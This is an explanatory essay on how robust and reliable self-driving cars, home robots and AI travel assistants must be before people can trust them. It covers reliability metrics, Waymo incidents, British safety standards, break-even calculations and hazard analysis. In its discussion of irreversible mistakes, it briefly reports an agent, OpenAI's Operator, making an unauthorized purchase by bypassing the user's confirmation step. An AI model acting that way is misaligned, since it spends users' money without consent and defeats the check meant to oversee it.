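# Making Self-Driving Vehicles, Home Robots and Personal Assistants Robust Enough to Trust

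## What robustness and flexibility mean, and why these machines need both

Self-driving vehicles, home robots and personal assistants carry out everyday tasks for people in places their makers do not control, often with nobody checking each action. A self-driving vehicle takes a passenger across town with no one at the wheel. A home robot clears a kitchen table after dinner. A personal assistant, here meaning software that acts through websites and accounts as well as answering questions, rebooks a trip after an airline cancels a flight. Engineers call this kind of software an agent because it completes a task through a series of actions.

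Self-driving vehicles, home robots and personal assistants have little hardware in common, but they share a difficulty that the AI researcher François Chollet described in *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019). A score on a fixed task is a fair measure of a machine if that task, exactly as specified, is all anyone wants from it. This is true of a chess program but not of a self-driving car, which must also cope with situations its developer did not plan for. Chollet named all three fields as ones where people had come to regard robustness and flexibility as important requirements.

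### The terms, applied to the three tasks

Robustness is a system's ability to keep performing acceptably when its inputs, surroundings or components differ from those it was designed for or trained on. A robust car holds its lane in heavy rain, or with mud on one camera. A robust home robot keeps its grip on a wet plate. A robust assistant still finds the right fare after an airline changes the date format on its site. In each case, the system uses the same method under worse or different conditions.

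Flexibility is the ability to do a task in a new way or a new place when the familiar way does not work. If the usual road is closed, the car takes another. If the dishwasher is full, the robot stacks the plates by the sink. If no flight has a free seat that day, the assistant looks at trains and has to judge whether the traveller would accept one.

*On the Measure of Intelligence* defines robustness more narrowly, as the ability to handle new examples of a known kind ("known unknowns"). Flexibility covers situations that no developer could have foreseen, across a broad family of related tasks. Chollet's example is a robot that enters a random kitchen and makes a cup of coffee. Engineers who test deployed systems tend to use a wider sense of robustness, which includes changed surroundings. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) measures robustness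 in this wider sense as the agent's success rate under altered conditions divided by its success rate under ordinary ones, capped at 1. An assistant that normally completes 80 rebookings in 100, but only 60 after the airline renames the fields in its booking form, would score 0.75. An assistant that completes 30 in both cases would score 1, so the definition of robustness still needs the word "acceptable".

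Reliability is how consistently a system does what it should over repeated use under stated conditions. Pan, Hong and Xie (2026) argue in *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* that nobody can assess a claim of reliability without a definition of failure, a description of the operating conditions, and evidence. An average success rate supplies none of these, and it doesn't show how failures are distributed across tasks. Rabanser and colleagues therefore run each task several times, record the share of successes p, and average (2p − 1)² over all tasks. For example, two assistants might each succeed half the time on an even mix of domestic and international trips. If one always succeeds on domestic trips and always fails on international ones, its consistency is 1. If the other has a 50% chance of success on every trip, its consistency is 0. A user of the first assistant can learn which trips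 to give it. Consistency is only part of reliability, since an assistant that failed every time would also score 1.

Distribution shift is a difference between the situations a system learned from and those it is used in. *The Next Decade in AI* (Marcus, 2020) gives a small example. A simple neural network learns to copy binary numbers, but its training examples are all even, so they all end in 0. It correctly copies 1110, which was not in its training examples, but when given 1111, it also returns 1110. The network has learned that the last digit is always 0, instead of the intended rule of copying every digit.

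Roadworks change a vehicle's surroundings in a similar way. Many self-driving vehicles rely on detailed maps that their makers prepare beforehand, and a road crew can make the street differ from the map overnight. Infobae's *Waymo retira 4.500 robotaxis en EE. UU* (2026) describes this mismatch in its account of 11 vehicles that entered closed freeway lanes after 1 October 2026. The vehicles belong to Waymo, the driverless taxi company owned by Google's parent, Alphabet. A home robot faces such changes constantly, because each household has different belongings, arranges them differently and keeps moving them.

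Rare cases are situations that are each uncommon, but there are so many kinds that a widely used system meets some of them every day. The Straits Times' *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control* describes the one behind a Waymo recall, in which a car followed a police officer's directions, something then briefly obstructed the officer, and a collision followed. WFTV's *Waymo suspends all driverless taxi rides on US freeways* (2026) describes another, in which a car tried to pass highway patrol officers who were conducting a traffic break, which means slowing or holding all the traffic behind them. Roadworks are not rare in this sense, because a vehicle may pass some every hour.

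Situations that are individually rare can be frequent in total when a service makes many trips. Waymo provides over 500,000 paid driverless trips a week, according to InsideEVs' *Waymo And Uber's Robotaxi Partnership Is Ending*. Suppose there are a thousand kinds of odd situation, each arising once in a million trips. Any one kind would turn up about once a fortnight, but together they would turn up roughly 70 times a day. An engineer who had prepared for the hundred best-known kinds would still have to expect more than 60 odd situations a day from the rest.

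### Why an advertising system can be wrong more often

MIT IDE's *Gary Marcus Probes AI's Limitations* (2017) reports that Marcus, a psychologist and persistent critic of claims made for machine learning, told an MIT seminar in November 2017 that 80% accuracy might do for advertising or recommendation engines but not for medical diagnosis or autonomous vehicles. The comparison is sound because risk depends on how severe errors are as well as how often they occur. Pan and colleagues express risk as the probability of a violation multiplied by its expected severity. An advertising system that picks the wrong advertisement one time in five errs often, but the severity is close to zero because the viewer scrolls past. For a car or a robot, the expected severity is large. Most failures do no harm but a few are catastrophic, so even the average severity can mislead.

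Some of the difference comes from how much the owner controls the surroundings. An advertising system chooses from a catalogue and fills a space on a page, and its owner controls both. Factories can also adapt the surroundings to their robots. Market Business News' *Physical AI takes robots into factory pilots and home trials* notes that when BMW tried a humanoid robot at its South Carolina plant in 2025, it added safety barriers and partitions and improved the plant's 5G coverage. Families won't partition their kitchens, so a home robot has to work with the table as they left it, with a wine glass among the plates. Vargas (2026), in *Home robots can already walk*, argues that hands with touch sensing and force control are not enough for such chores until the robot can use them reliably by itself.

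Some mistakes are also harder to undo than others. A bad advertisement is replaced at the next page load, but a broken glass or a collision can't be undone. Software actions vary, since an airline may refund a ticket but a sent message can't be taken back. Rabanser and colleagues cite an incident in which Operator, an OpenAI agent, made an unauthorized purchase by bypassing the step where the user should have confirmed it.

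The people involved have no training either. Waymo lets riders aged 13 and over travel alone in eight US cities, as FOX 13's *Waymo expands driverless rides to teens in Tampa, other U.S. cities* reports, and the company forbids any passenger to sit in the driver's seat. The trip's safety cannot depend on what such a rider knows or does. Users of assistants also word the same request differently. One writes "cancel my subscription" and another "end my plan", and an assistant that handles only the first wording is of little use to the public. Rabanser and colleagues found that many models lost accuracy when the researchers rephrased the instruction, even though most of these models coped well with broken tools and altered data formats.

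Last, nobody checks each step these machines take. A programmer who reads an AI system's suggested code before accepting it catches many of its errors, and Rabanser and colleagues credit this review with the wide adoption of coding assistants that are far from perfect. Without a reviewer, those errors take effect. They judge that an agent that succeeds on 90% of tasks and fails unpredictably on the rest may be useful as a person's assistant but unacceptable on its own. Unchecked errors also accumulate over the steps of a task, a problem an advertising system doesn't have because it has no such sequence to complete. If rebooking a trip takes ten steps, each with an 80% chance of being right, and the errors are independent, all ten will be right about 11% of the time. That figure is only a rough guide, because real errors are seldom independent and a good agent notices some of them.

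### Marcus's argument and what companies have since deployed

In a 2017 talk, Marcus said that domestic robots and safe, reliable driverless cars still had a long way to go, and that many technologies worked in the laboratory but not in daily life. He also called machine learning "hard to debug, revise, and verify", which is a complaint about engineering practice more than about any particular error rate.

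In his 2020 paper, he set out the goal of robust artificial intelligence, meaning systems that apply what they know systematically and reliably, reason flexibly, and carry what they learn from one context to another, as one would expect of an ordinary adult. He argued that only such systems could be trusted in homes and on roads. He contrasted them with "pointillistic" systems, which succeed in many cases but fail in others that look much the same, like an image classifier that recognises school buses but not one lying on its side in the snow. He attributed these failures to a lack of cognitive models, meaning explicit, updatable records of which things exist, what properties they have and how they relate to one another. He expected this lack to limit what domestic robots could safely do, and he did not expect more data to make up for it. He proposed combining machine learning with cognitive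 models, stored knowledge and reasoning.

The 2017 remark is now out of date as a description of driverless cars, at least on city streets. Waymo's paid rides grew from about 50,000 a week in May 2024 to more than 500,000, in 15 markets, according to UA.News' *Waymo opens robotaxi access to teens in six US cities*. But in November 2026 the California Department of Motor Vehicles barred the company's cars from the state's freeways as an "imminent hazard" after they repeatedly entered active construction zones, and Waymo then suspended driverless freeway trips nationally. Billy Riggs, a professor at the University of San Francisco, told a television station that the data show autonomous vehicles are safer than human drivers, but he also shared Marcus's concern that the vehicle often "can't understand context", WFTV reports.

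Home robots have progressed much less. 1X, an American company with Norwegian roots, opened pre-orders for its humanoid NEO in October 2025. SMARTmania's *Žehlení, zalévání i úklid* reports that the first robots will do only basic chores alone, with cooking blocked at first, and that a company employee wearing a virtual-reality headset will guide them through unfamiliar tasks. Figure, a Californian competitor, says its robots completed 56% of trials of household tasks in 30 homes where they had not trained. The Chinese carmaker Xpeng expects its humanoid to do household work in one to two years, but TechRadar's *Xpeng’s ‘human-like’ robot will hit homes in ‘one to two years’* expresses some doubt about that forecast.

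It is harder to tell whether Marcus was right about the remedy. A working robotaxi is not much evidence against him, because its maps are an explicit model of the street, and he exempted autonomous driving from his complaint that few researchers worked on such models. Agents built on language models are a better test. Rabanser and colleagues compared 15 models released between early 2024 and mid-2026 and found that accuracy had risen substantially but overall reliability only a little. Reliability improved moderately on structured customer-service tasks and barely on open-ended ones. These results fit his description of spotty, unpredictable failure, but they do not show that missing cognitive models are the cause.

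Reliability would not be enough for trust either, as Marcus noted in 2020. An article in The Conversation on the same three kinds of machine argued that people also need explanations of a system's decisions and some recourse, such as compensation, when it harms them. Recourse lets people trust an imperfect system. The article described these requirements as educated guesses because nobody had yet run the experiments.

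### Stopping against improvising

The easiest way to keep a machine from erring in an unfamiliar situation is to have it stop. Pan and colleagues consider a system reliable if it detects a gap in its own reasoning and then abstains or passes the matter to a person. Taken to an extreme, this rule would produce a robot that avoids breaking glasses by never picking one up. NEO's privacy controls involve a mild version of this tradeoff. If an owner marks the bathroom as off limits, the robot will stay out and so won't clean it.

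Improvisation makes a machine more useful and harder to verify. If a robot has ten permitted responses, testers can try each of them under many conditions, but they can't list in advance the responses it might compose on the spot. Broad sets of test tasks are of limited help because, as *On the Measure of Intelligence* points out, developers know the tasks in advance and can prepare for them. Measurements also show some sign of this conflict. Rabanser and colleagues found that smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones. They suggested, but did not test, the explanation that larger models vary more from run to run because they have more ways to solve a problem.

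NEO's maker uses the sessions with remote employees to teach the robot new skills, which is supposed to make it more flexible. But each new skill makes some of the earlier test results doubtful, because they apply to the version that the testers examined. Pan and colleagues want engineers to repeat the affected tests whenever the model, its tools or its instructions change.

Designers usually settle for flexibility within limits. A car may choose a new route but must follow the traffic rules. An assistant may search freely but must ask before it pays. Makers also restrict the machine to an operating domain, the stated conditions in which it may work by itself. When the machine reaches any of these limits, it needs a safe fallback, and stopping is not always safe. Infobae reports that the US road-safety regulator is reviewing cases in which Waymo's cars unexpectedly blocked the road, along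 with the cars' responses to emergency vehicles.

| Machine and task | Who is harmed | How fast | Can anyone undo it? | Is stopping safe? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-driving vehicle: a drive across town | Passengers, pedestrians, road workers, people in other vehicles | Within seconds | A wrong turn, yes; a collision, no | Often on a quiet street; not in a fast lane or in the path of an ambulance |
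| Home robot: clearing a kitchen table | People and pets close by; the owner's belongings | Within seconds | A misplaced plate, yes; a broken glass or an injury, no | Usually, if it can stay upright and is not holding something hot or heavy |
| Personal assistant: rebooking a trip | Mainly the user; also fellow travellers and anyone whose data it handles | The action takes a moment; the user may discover it days later | Sometimes, at a cost, if the airline allows it | Before the first commitment, yes; halfway through, perhaps not |

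The assistant's last entry is easy to overlook because the harm comes from stopping, which seems safe for software. An assistant that cancels the old ticket and then stops to ask about the new one may leave the traveller with neither. Buying the new ticket first removes that danger, though the traveller then holds two tickets for a while. A car on a freeway can't reorder its steps in this way. Remote staff can advise it when a scene is ambiguous, but Infobae notes that their help is not always enough when conditions change abruptly at high speed.

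## Deciding how reliable is reliable enough

A trust threshold is the level of performance, for a given severity of failure, at which a system may act without a person checking each action. Setting one requires estimates of how often the system fails and how severe the failures are, which together make up risk. It also requires an estimate of exposure, which is how much people will use the system, measured in miles, tasks or hours. Multiplying frequency, severity and exposure gives the expected harm, such as injuries per year. A designer can then calculate the failure rate the system has to achieve from the amount of harm people will tolerate.

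Suppose a taxi service makes 500,000 driverless trips a week, about as many as Waymo, and its operator will accept at most one serious injury a year caused by its cars. That is 26 million trips a year, so its cars may cause a serious injury on at most one trip in 26 million. A pilot service with 1,000 trips a day could meet the same yearly limit with an injury rate about 70 times higher. A yearly limit therefore becomes harder to meet as a fleet grows, while a fixed rate per trip lets total harm grow with the fleet. Aviation uses a rate, and the US Federal Aviation Administration's target, cited by Rabanser and colleagues, is one catastrophic error per billion flight hours.

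Severe failures need their own threshold. Rabanser and colleagues leave safety out of their overall reliability score because an agent that does catastrophic harm 1% of the time could still score well on average. They treat any decline in safety as a breach of a hard constraint, which good results elsewhere cannot offset.

### Rival standards for driving

*A Review of Conceptualizations of Safety and Risk in Current Automated Driving* (2025) distinguishes an absolute notion of safety, under which no risk is tolerable, from a relative one, under which a sufficiently low risk is. Vehicles in open traffic can meet only the relative standard. A law written with the absolute standard in mind leaves developers unsure of their obligations and, at worst, keeps the technology off the road. People disagree about what "sufficiently low" should mean.

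The most familiar answer is that a self-driving car should be safer than the average human driver. *Positive Trust Balance for Self-Driving Car Deployment* (2020) calls this a positive risk balance and notes that people usually state it in terms of deaths, although injuries and property damage matter too. The comparison is fair only if the human figures come from similar roads and conditions. A car that drives only on dry city streets should not be compared with a national average that includes icy country roads.

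The average crash rate is also a low standard, because it includes drunk, tired and distracted drivers. Suppose a tenth of drivers cause half of all crashes, and everyone drives the same distance. The other nine tenths then crash at about 56% of the average rate. If one of them switches to a self-driving car that crashes 10% less often than average, that person's risk of crashing rises by about 60%.

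Britain has chosen a higher bar. The Automated Vehicles Act 2024 requires ministers to publish a statement of safety principles. According to *Automated Vehicles Act 2024 Explanatory Notes* (2024), the principles aim for vehicles at least as safe as "careful and competent human drivers". The Act also requires that the vehicles make roads safer. The Law Commissions, which advise on legal reform, had consulted on the "careful and competent" standard and two others: safer overall than the average driver, and as safe as a driver who never causes an accident through their own fault. The government's consultation paper *Automated vehicles* (2026) reports that everyone who responded wanted the vehicles to be safer than human drivers in general, but that they agreed on little else.

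The draft principles in that paper set the standard at "equivalent to" careful and competent drivers. Some respondents to an earlier call for evidence thought this unambitious for a machine. The government replied that nobody had defined a higher standard in a measurable way, and that adopting one would delay vehicles that could reduce casualties. It also rejected a numerical target, such as a fixed percentage reduction in collisions, because early fleets will be too small to produce statistically meaningful results and collision figures arrive only after the vehicles are in use. According to BIBA (2026), the British insurance brokers' association, the consultation ran until 9 September 2026, and ministers expect to put the final statement before Parliament in 2027.

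The draft describes behaviour instead of setting a number. Its ten principles cover matters such as anticipating hazards, adapting to the weather and responding to emergency services. The Dutch vehicle authority is considering a similar approach, with a benchmark of a driver good enough to enter the training programme for driving examiners. The advantage of judging behaviour is that an assessor can observe it before release. The weakness is that the government assumes careful behaviour will produce fewer casualties, yet warns in the same paper that automated vehicles may introduce risks of their own. The Act partly addresses this by requiring ministers to report on the vehicles' performance every year.

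A car can pass one of these tests and fail the other. Waymo's cars may crash less often than the average driver, but they entered the closed freeway lanes, which a careful and competent driver would not have done.

British workplace law suggests another approach, which sets no fixed level. Employers must reduce risks "so far as is reasonably practicable". In Edwards v National Coal Board (1949), the Court of Appeal interpreted this to mean that an employer must take a precaution unless its cost is grossly disproportionate to the risk it removes. Applied to cars, this would oblige a maker to make a cheap fix to a known fault even if its fleet already outperformed every human driver, a duty that a comparison with humans does not create. *Redefining Safety for Autonomous Vehicles* (2024) includes negligence among the reasons why being safer than a human driver overall is not enough. The drawback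 is that the standard has no defined end point, and a developer and a regulator may disagree about what is disproportionate.

*Redefining Safety for Autonomous Vehicles* also lists risk transfer, where a technology makes some people safer at the expense of others. Suppose human drivers in a city kill 60 vehicle occupants and 40 pedestrians a year, and automated cars would kill 20 occupants and 50 pedestrians. Total deaths would fall by 30%, but pedestrian deaths would rise by 25%, even though pedestrians don't benefit from the ride. A rule against making any group worse off would ban these cars. The British draft comes close to such a rule. *Automated vehicles* says that overall improvement should not come at the expense of any group of road users, but the principle itself forbids only a "disproportionate increase" in a group's risk, which leaves room for a small one.

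A developer could apply all of these standards together. Beating the average driver would be the minimum, careful and competent driving would be the test for release, and the duty to make every reasonable improvement would continue after release. The rule about groups would apply throughout.

### Deploying early or waiting

The best-known case for a low threshold comes from RAND, an American research organisation. In *The Enemy of Good* (2017), Nidhi Kalra and David Groves modelled US road deaths under policies that allowed automated cars once they were 10%, 75% or 90% safer than the average human driver. Canadian Underwriter's *Introducing autonomous vehicles sooner could save “hundreds of thousands” of lives* reports that the 10% policy could prevent thousands more deaths than the stricter policies over 15 years, and possibly hundreds of thousands more over 30. It saved more lives in nearly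 all the short-term conditions modelled and in all the long-term ones. The cars would start saving lives sooner, and driving in real traffic would help their makers improve them faster. In RAND's *Why Waiting for Perfect Autonomous Vehicles May Cost Lives*, Kalra calls waiting for flawless cars a clear example of the perfect being the enemy of the good.

The case for waiting rests mainly on how people react to crashes. Liu, Wang and Vincent, in *Self-Driving Vehicles against Human Drivers*, accept that early deployment seems sensible judged by lives saved, but warn that it may backfire. Cars only slightly safer than human drivers would still cause many accidents, and an alarmed public might then refuse to use even the better versions that came later. Shariff, Bonnefon and Rahwan (2021), in *How safe is safe enough?*, point to an American Automobile Association poll in which the share of Americans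 too afraid to ride in a self-driving car rose from 63% in October 2017 to 73% in April 2018, a period in which an Uber test car killed a pedestrian in Arizona. They also describe "betrayal aversion", the tendency to react especially badly when a safety device does harm. In one experiment, people preferred a vaccine with a 2% chance of not working to one with a 1% chance of not working and a 0.01% chance of causing harm.

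A more practical objection is that a 10% advantage is too small to confirm without an enormous amount of driving, so a regulator who adopted that threshold could not tell whether a new car had met it.

The two sides disagree less about values than about how far early crashes would reduce later use. The evidence so far is mixed. Fear rose in 2018, but Waymo's paid rides have since grown about tenfold. The company's sharpest setback came when a California regulator barred its cars from freeways. RAND's argument is strong if the first cars improve quickly and people keep riding in them, but weaker for a company whose early failures could lead a regulator to stop the whole fleet.

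### How much safer people want automated cars to be

Shariff and colleagues ran three surveys of Americans, with 4,566 participants in total. In the first, they asked some participants how much safer than the average driver a self-driving taxi would have to be before they would ride in it, and asked others the same about a human taxi driver. Only 11% would ride in a self-driving car that was 10% safer than the average driver. The median participant believed that 66% of accidents would disappear if everyone drove as they did, and people who rated their own driving highly required self-driving cars to be safer.

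In the third survey, the researchers told half the participants that most people overrate themselves. This lowered participants' estimates of their own driving and the standard they set for human taxi drivers, but had no significant effect on the standard they set for self-driving cars. Overconfidence is therefore probably not the main reason people hold self-driving cars to such a high standard.

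Liu and colleagues used a less direct method in China and South Korea. They showed people a series of risks, such as one death a year for every 10,000 people, and asked how acceptable each would be. One group judged human-driven traffic and another judged self-driving traffic. The researchers compared the frequencies that equal shares of each group accepted, and calculated that people wanted self-driving cars to be roughly four to five times as safe as human-driven ones in terms of deaths. The ratio for property damage was 3.5 in both countries. The Chinese figures come from a survey of 499 people that *How Safe Is Safe Enough for Self‐Driving Vehicles?* (Liu, Yang and Xu, 2019) had already used to introduce the method, so only the Korean data test whether the result holds elsewhere.

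The same study gives a reason not to turn such answers directly into law. Half the Korean participants would accept a yearly risk of death from human-driven traffic of about 1 in 100,000. The actual risk was more than eight times as high, yet Koreans still use their roads. When the benefits are large and familiar, people evidently put up with risks that they call unacceptable.

British answers suggest a lower demand for safety. Suraci's *Safety drives public support of automated vehicles* reports a December 2024 survey of 1,000 people by the research company DG Cities. About 37% would use a vehicle as safe as a competent and careful driver, 57% would use a slightly safer one, and three quarters would use a much safer one. Only 4% would use one slightly less safe. These figures are not directly comparable with the American ones because the British baseline was already a good driver.

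Most of these surveys ask about riding in or buying the cars, which leaves out people who encounter them on foot. *Community Driving-Safety Deterioration as a Push Factor for Public Endorsement of AI* (2026) cites a 2018 study in which pedestrians and cyclists viewed automated vehicles more favourably than regular drivers did. Pedestrians and cyclists may be comparing the vehicles with the drivers who endanger them, while drivers compare the vehicles with themselves.

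### Justified trust and felt trust

Surveys measure how much people trust a machine, not whether it is trustworthy. A machine is trustworthy if it meets a suitable reliability threshold under the conditions in which people use it, and trust is justified when someone has good evidence that it does. Both too little trust and too much cause harm. For example, someone who distrusts a safer car may refuse it and keep the higher risk of driving, while someone who trusts a car too much may doze off when it needs supervision and take on a risk that its maker never accepted.

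Public trust in driverless taxis is low in the United States. In an August 2025 YouGov poll, 53% of adults said they would not be comfortable riding in one under any circumstances, and 78% would choose a human driver even if cost and convenience were the same. AAA Foundation's *Trends in U.S. Drivers' Perceptions and Attitudes Toward Vehicle Automation* finds that between 2019 and 2025 drivers came to prefer Level 2 systems, which steer and brake while the driver supervises, and to see them as safer. These opinions are not evidence of how safe the vehicles are.

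Liu and colleagues asked 292 Chinese students to imagine a taxi ride and told them that the driver, human or machine, had the average safety record of all human drivers. The students found the machine's risk less acceptable, and lower trust accounted for the difference. This looks like prejudice, although a student might reasonably doubt that anyone knew a new machine's record so precisely. Shariff and colleagues mention anecdotes of the opposite error, in which passengers get in nervous but soon become comfortable and then trust the car too much.

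A designer should therefore try to match felt trust to justified trust, not simply raise it. The Department for Transport's *Statement of safety principles public perceptions research* (2026) found that drivers and non-drivers in workshops in Leicester, Stirling and rural Norfolk put most trust in independent certification and real-world safety results, and distrusted information directly from manufacturers. Participants also tended to assume that a careful and competent driver would have avoided any accident described to them. A regulator who uses the phrase "careful and competent driver" without explaining it may lead people to expect cars that never crash.

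### The break-even point for an assistant

Most errors by a personal assistant cost time or money, so a user can calculate a threshold directly. Let G be the gain when the assistant succeeds, L the loss when it fails, and p the probability of success. If the user checks nothing, the expected benefit is pG − (1 − p)L. This is positive only when

p > L / (G + L).

Suppose the assistant saves 10 minutes each time it books a trip correctly, and a wrong booking takes 300 minutes to sort out. The break-even success rate is 300/310, or 96.8%. At 90%, the user would lose an average of 21 minutes per booking.

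L has to be the average loss over all failures, and rare disasters can dominate it. If one failure in a hundred cost 30,000 minutes instead of 300, the average loss would almost double to 597 minutes, and the threshold would rise to 98.4%. Some losses don't belong in the formula, because the time a user saves doesn't compensate a colleague whose private messages the assistant sent to a stranger. Such failures need a separate limit, for the same reason that safer rides for passengers don't justify more pedestrian deaths.

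The user can also check each result before it takes effect. Rabanser and colleagues cite a study by the AI company Anthropic in which unreliability, including the burden of checking, was the most common concern about AI among more than 80,000 people. Suppose a check takes 3 minutes and catches every error, and the user makes the booking personally whenever it finds one. The expected benefit is then 10p − 3 minutes, which is positive if the success rate p is above 30%.

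| Success rate | Minutes gained per booking, unchecked | Minutes gained per booking, with a 3-minute check |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | −21.0 | 6.0 |
| 95% | −5.5 | 6.5 |
| 97% | 0.7 | 6.7 |
| 99% | 6.9 | 6.9 |
| 99.9% | 9.7 | 7.0 |

The table shows that 96.8% is too low a threshold for anyone who can check the assistant's work. An unchecked assistant that succeeds 97% of the time is barely better than no assistant, and checking its work saves another six minutes per booking on average. Skipping the check is better only above 99%, where the expected loss from errors, (1 − p)L, is less than the time the check takes. If checking took as long as doing the task, it would never be worthwhile, and the threshold would return to 96.8%. Real checks also miss some errors, so checking is less valuable than the table suggests.

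An assistant that could accurately estimate its chance of being wrong would save much of this effort. Rabanser and colleagues call an agent calibrated if its stated confidence matches its success rate. For example, it succeeds on 80% of the tasks where it reports 80% confidence. With a well-calibrated assistant, the user could check only the bookings where its confidence is below 99%. The researchers list this kind of predictability among the areas that most need work.

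### How errors add up over a task

These success rates apply to whole tasks, so a designer has to convert them into a target for each step. If errors are independent, the chance of completing n steps without an error is sⁿ, where s is the chance of getting one step right. At 99% per step, a 20-step task is flawless about 82% of the time. For the same task, a 90% success rate requires about 99.5% per step, the 96.8% break-even point requires about 99.8%, and the 99% threshold for skipping the check requires 99.95%.

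Recovering from errors improves these figures. If the assistant notices and repairs half of its errors, 99% per step becomes 99.5%, and the 20-step task succeeds about 90% of the time. If it repairs nine errors in ten, the task succeeds about 98% of the time. Teaching an assistant to confirm that a booking went through may therefore be worth as much as making each step more accurate. But recovery works only if the assistant detects the error and can still reverse it. It may also cause new errors, as when an assistant retries a payment after a slow response and pays twice.

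Real errors tend to cluster on difficult tasks. For the same average accuracy per step, this leaves more tasks with no errors, but also some with several, which are harder to repair. Multiplying per-step accuracies is useful for setting a first target for each step, but a designer still has to measure success on complete tasks.

### Three thresholds for a home robot

A robot that clears a table can leave the job unfinished, break something or hurt someone. A single success rate would hide the differences between these outcomes.

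An unfinished chore does little harm. If a cleared table saves the owner 15 minutes and a half-cleared one wastes 5, the break-even formula gives a threshold of only 25%, as long as nothing is damaged. The 56% completion rate that Figure reports for its household trials would be well above that.

Breakage is worse, but an owner can still put a price on it. Suppose the owner considers a broken glass as bad as losing an hour. A robot that finishes 56% of its chores, breaks a glass in 4% and leaves the rest unfinished would save the owner about 4 minutes per chore on average. If it finished as many chores but broke a glass in 12%, the losses would outweigh the time saved. The owner can't put a useful price on an heirloom, so they may forbid the robot to touch it.

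The manufacturer should set a hard limit on injuries across the whole fleet, because no amount of housework makes up for scalding a child. Suppose a robot handles 100 objects a day and hurts someone once in every million handlings. A single household would see an injury about once in 27 years, and its owner might consider the robot perfectly safe. But 100,000 such robots would cause ten injuries a day, and some of the victims would be children or visitors who never agreed to the risk.

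Because an unfinished chore does so little harm, a designer can let the robot leave some chores unfinished to reduce the other two risks. A robot that cannot confirm that its grip on a carving knife is secure can leave the knife on the table, and the owner only has to spend a few seconds putting it away.

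## Setting the limits of use and listing the hazards

A failure rate holds only for the conditions in which it was measured. A self-driving taxi that stays within its injury limit on dry city streets may far exceed it on an icy hill. The designer therefore specifies the machine's operating domain, meaning the conditions it is meant to work in, and then looks for anything that could cause harm inside that domain or at its edge.

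### Writing an operating domain

For cars, the manufacturer sets the limits of use. The Automated Vehicle Safety Consortium's *AVSC Best Practice for Describing an Operational Design Domain* (2020) offers companies and transport authorities a shared vocabulary for describing the roads and weather these limits cover.

The machine has to be able to check each limit. For a car, "no driving when visibility is below 100 metres" is a better limit than "no heavy rain" because it gives a threshold the car can measure against. Anything the domain doesn't mention should count as outside it, because a list of exclusions alone would permit every condition its author didn't think of. Some limits have to cover combinations of conditions, since a car may cope with rain by day and with darkness on dry roads, but not with rain at night.

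Short domains for the three tasks might look like this, with invented numbers:

| | Self-driving taxi | Table-clearing robot | Travel assistant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Place | Mapped streets in one city with speed limits up to 35 mph; no freeways | Kitchen and dining room on one level; no stairs | The user's calendar, one email account and four named travel sites |
| Conditions | Visibility above 100 m; no snow, ice or flooding; at most 25 mph on wet roads after dark | Lights on; floor dry and clear | Trips within Europe that start at least 48 hours from now |
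| People | Up to four passengers | An adult at home; no child or pet within 2 m | The user and any fellow travellers the user has named |
| Actions | Driving, picking up and setting down | Moving plates, cups and cutlery up to 1 kg; no sharp knives or hot pans | Searching; buying refundable tickets up to €200 each and €500 a month |
| At a limit | Pull over somewhere safe and call remote staff | Put down the load, settle into a stable posture and alert the owner | Complete or undo the current step, then ask |

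The limit on which objects the robot may handle is probably the hardest of these to apply, since the robot must recognise a sharp knife to leave it alone. Spending limits are the easiest, because ordinary software can check an amount against the limit.

### Who takes over at a limit

SAE International's *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021) provides the usual scale for assigning the fallback in cars, from Level 0 (no automation) to Level 5 (full automation). Up to Level 2, a human driver supervises throughout and is the fallback. At Level 3, the system does all the driving within its domain, but a person must be ready to take over when alerted. If that person fails to respond, the car may stop in its lane. At Level 4, the system must bring the car to a "minimal risk condition", such as parked at the roadside, without anyone's help. Level 5 removes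 the domain's limits on where and when the car can drive.

A driverless taxi has to be at Level 4 or above, because its only passenger may be asleep or too young to drive. Driving well isn't enough to qualify, because SAE International (2016) treats driving and the fallback as separate functions. A system may drive well throughout its domain and still need a person to take over when something breaks. The levels also describe the role a design gives someone, whether or not they perform it, so a person who stops watching the road while using cruise control still counts as the driver.

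Home robots and assistants have no equivalent to the levels of driving automation, but their designers must also decide whether the system or the user takes over when the system reaches a limit. An assistant that reaches a limit halfway through a booking and waits for the user to answer is like a Level 3 car, which relies on its driver to take over. If the user is on a plane, the assistant has no fallback.

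### Hazard analysis, step by step

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* (2023), known as the Machinery Regulation, sets out a method that also suits cars and assistants, although the law covers neither. The manufacturer first determines the machine's limits, including its intended use and any misuse that "readily predictable human behaviour" might lead to. A child hanging from a robot's arm would be an example. The manufacturer then lists the hazards, estimates the severity and probability of each possible injury, and decides which risks need reducing. It reduces them in a fixed order, first designing hazards out, then adding protection against those that remain, and finally warning users about the rest. Warnings come last because they work only if people heed them. The process is repeated as needed because a countermeasure can create a new hazard.

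Engineers who list hazards tend to begin with broken parts. For cars, the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) standard ISO 26262 (second edition, 2018) covers harm from faults in electrical and electronic systems, including their software. Engineers rate each hazardous event by its severity, by how often the car is in a situation where the event could cause harm, and by how easily the driver or others could avoid that harm. These ratings determine the required integrity level, from A to D, with D the most demanding. Minor risks require no special level.

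Removing the driver changes these ratings. Suppose a steering fault could kill someone in everyday driving, but almost any driver could correct it. The standard's table assigns it level B. If there is no driver and nobody else can prevent the crash, the same fault requires level D. A steering component good enough for an ordinary car may therefore be inadequate for a driverless one.

A car can also do harm when every part works as designed. For example, its software may fail to recognise a person carrying a mattress. ISO 21448, published in 2022, covers this kind of harm, along with harm from foreseeable misuse. The same distinction applies to home robots and personal assistants. A jammed finger motor is a fault, but a robot can work as designed and still fail to see a clear glass against a white tablecloth. An assistant can also work as designed and book the wrong week because it misread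 "next Friday".

ISO 21448 divides driving scenarios into four areas, according to whether the developer knows about them and whether the system handles them safely:

- **Known and safe.** A pedestrian uses a crossing in daylight. The developer keeps testing such cases to make sure that they stay safe.
- **Known and unsafe.** A pedestrian in dark clothing crosses a wet road at night. The developer improves the system or restricts its use until the remaining risk is acceptable.
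- **Unknown and unsafe.** Nobody has thought of the scenario, and the car would handle it badly. The developer searches for such cases by driving, simulation and deliberately strange tests, and each discovery joins the known ones.
- **Unknown and safe.** The car would cope with an odd event that nobody has considered. This does no harm, but the developer can't count it as evidence of safety.

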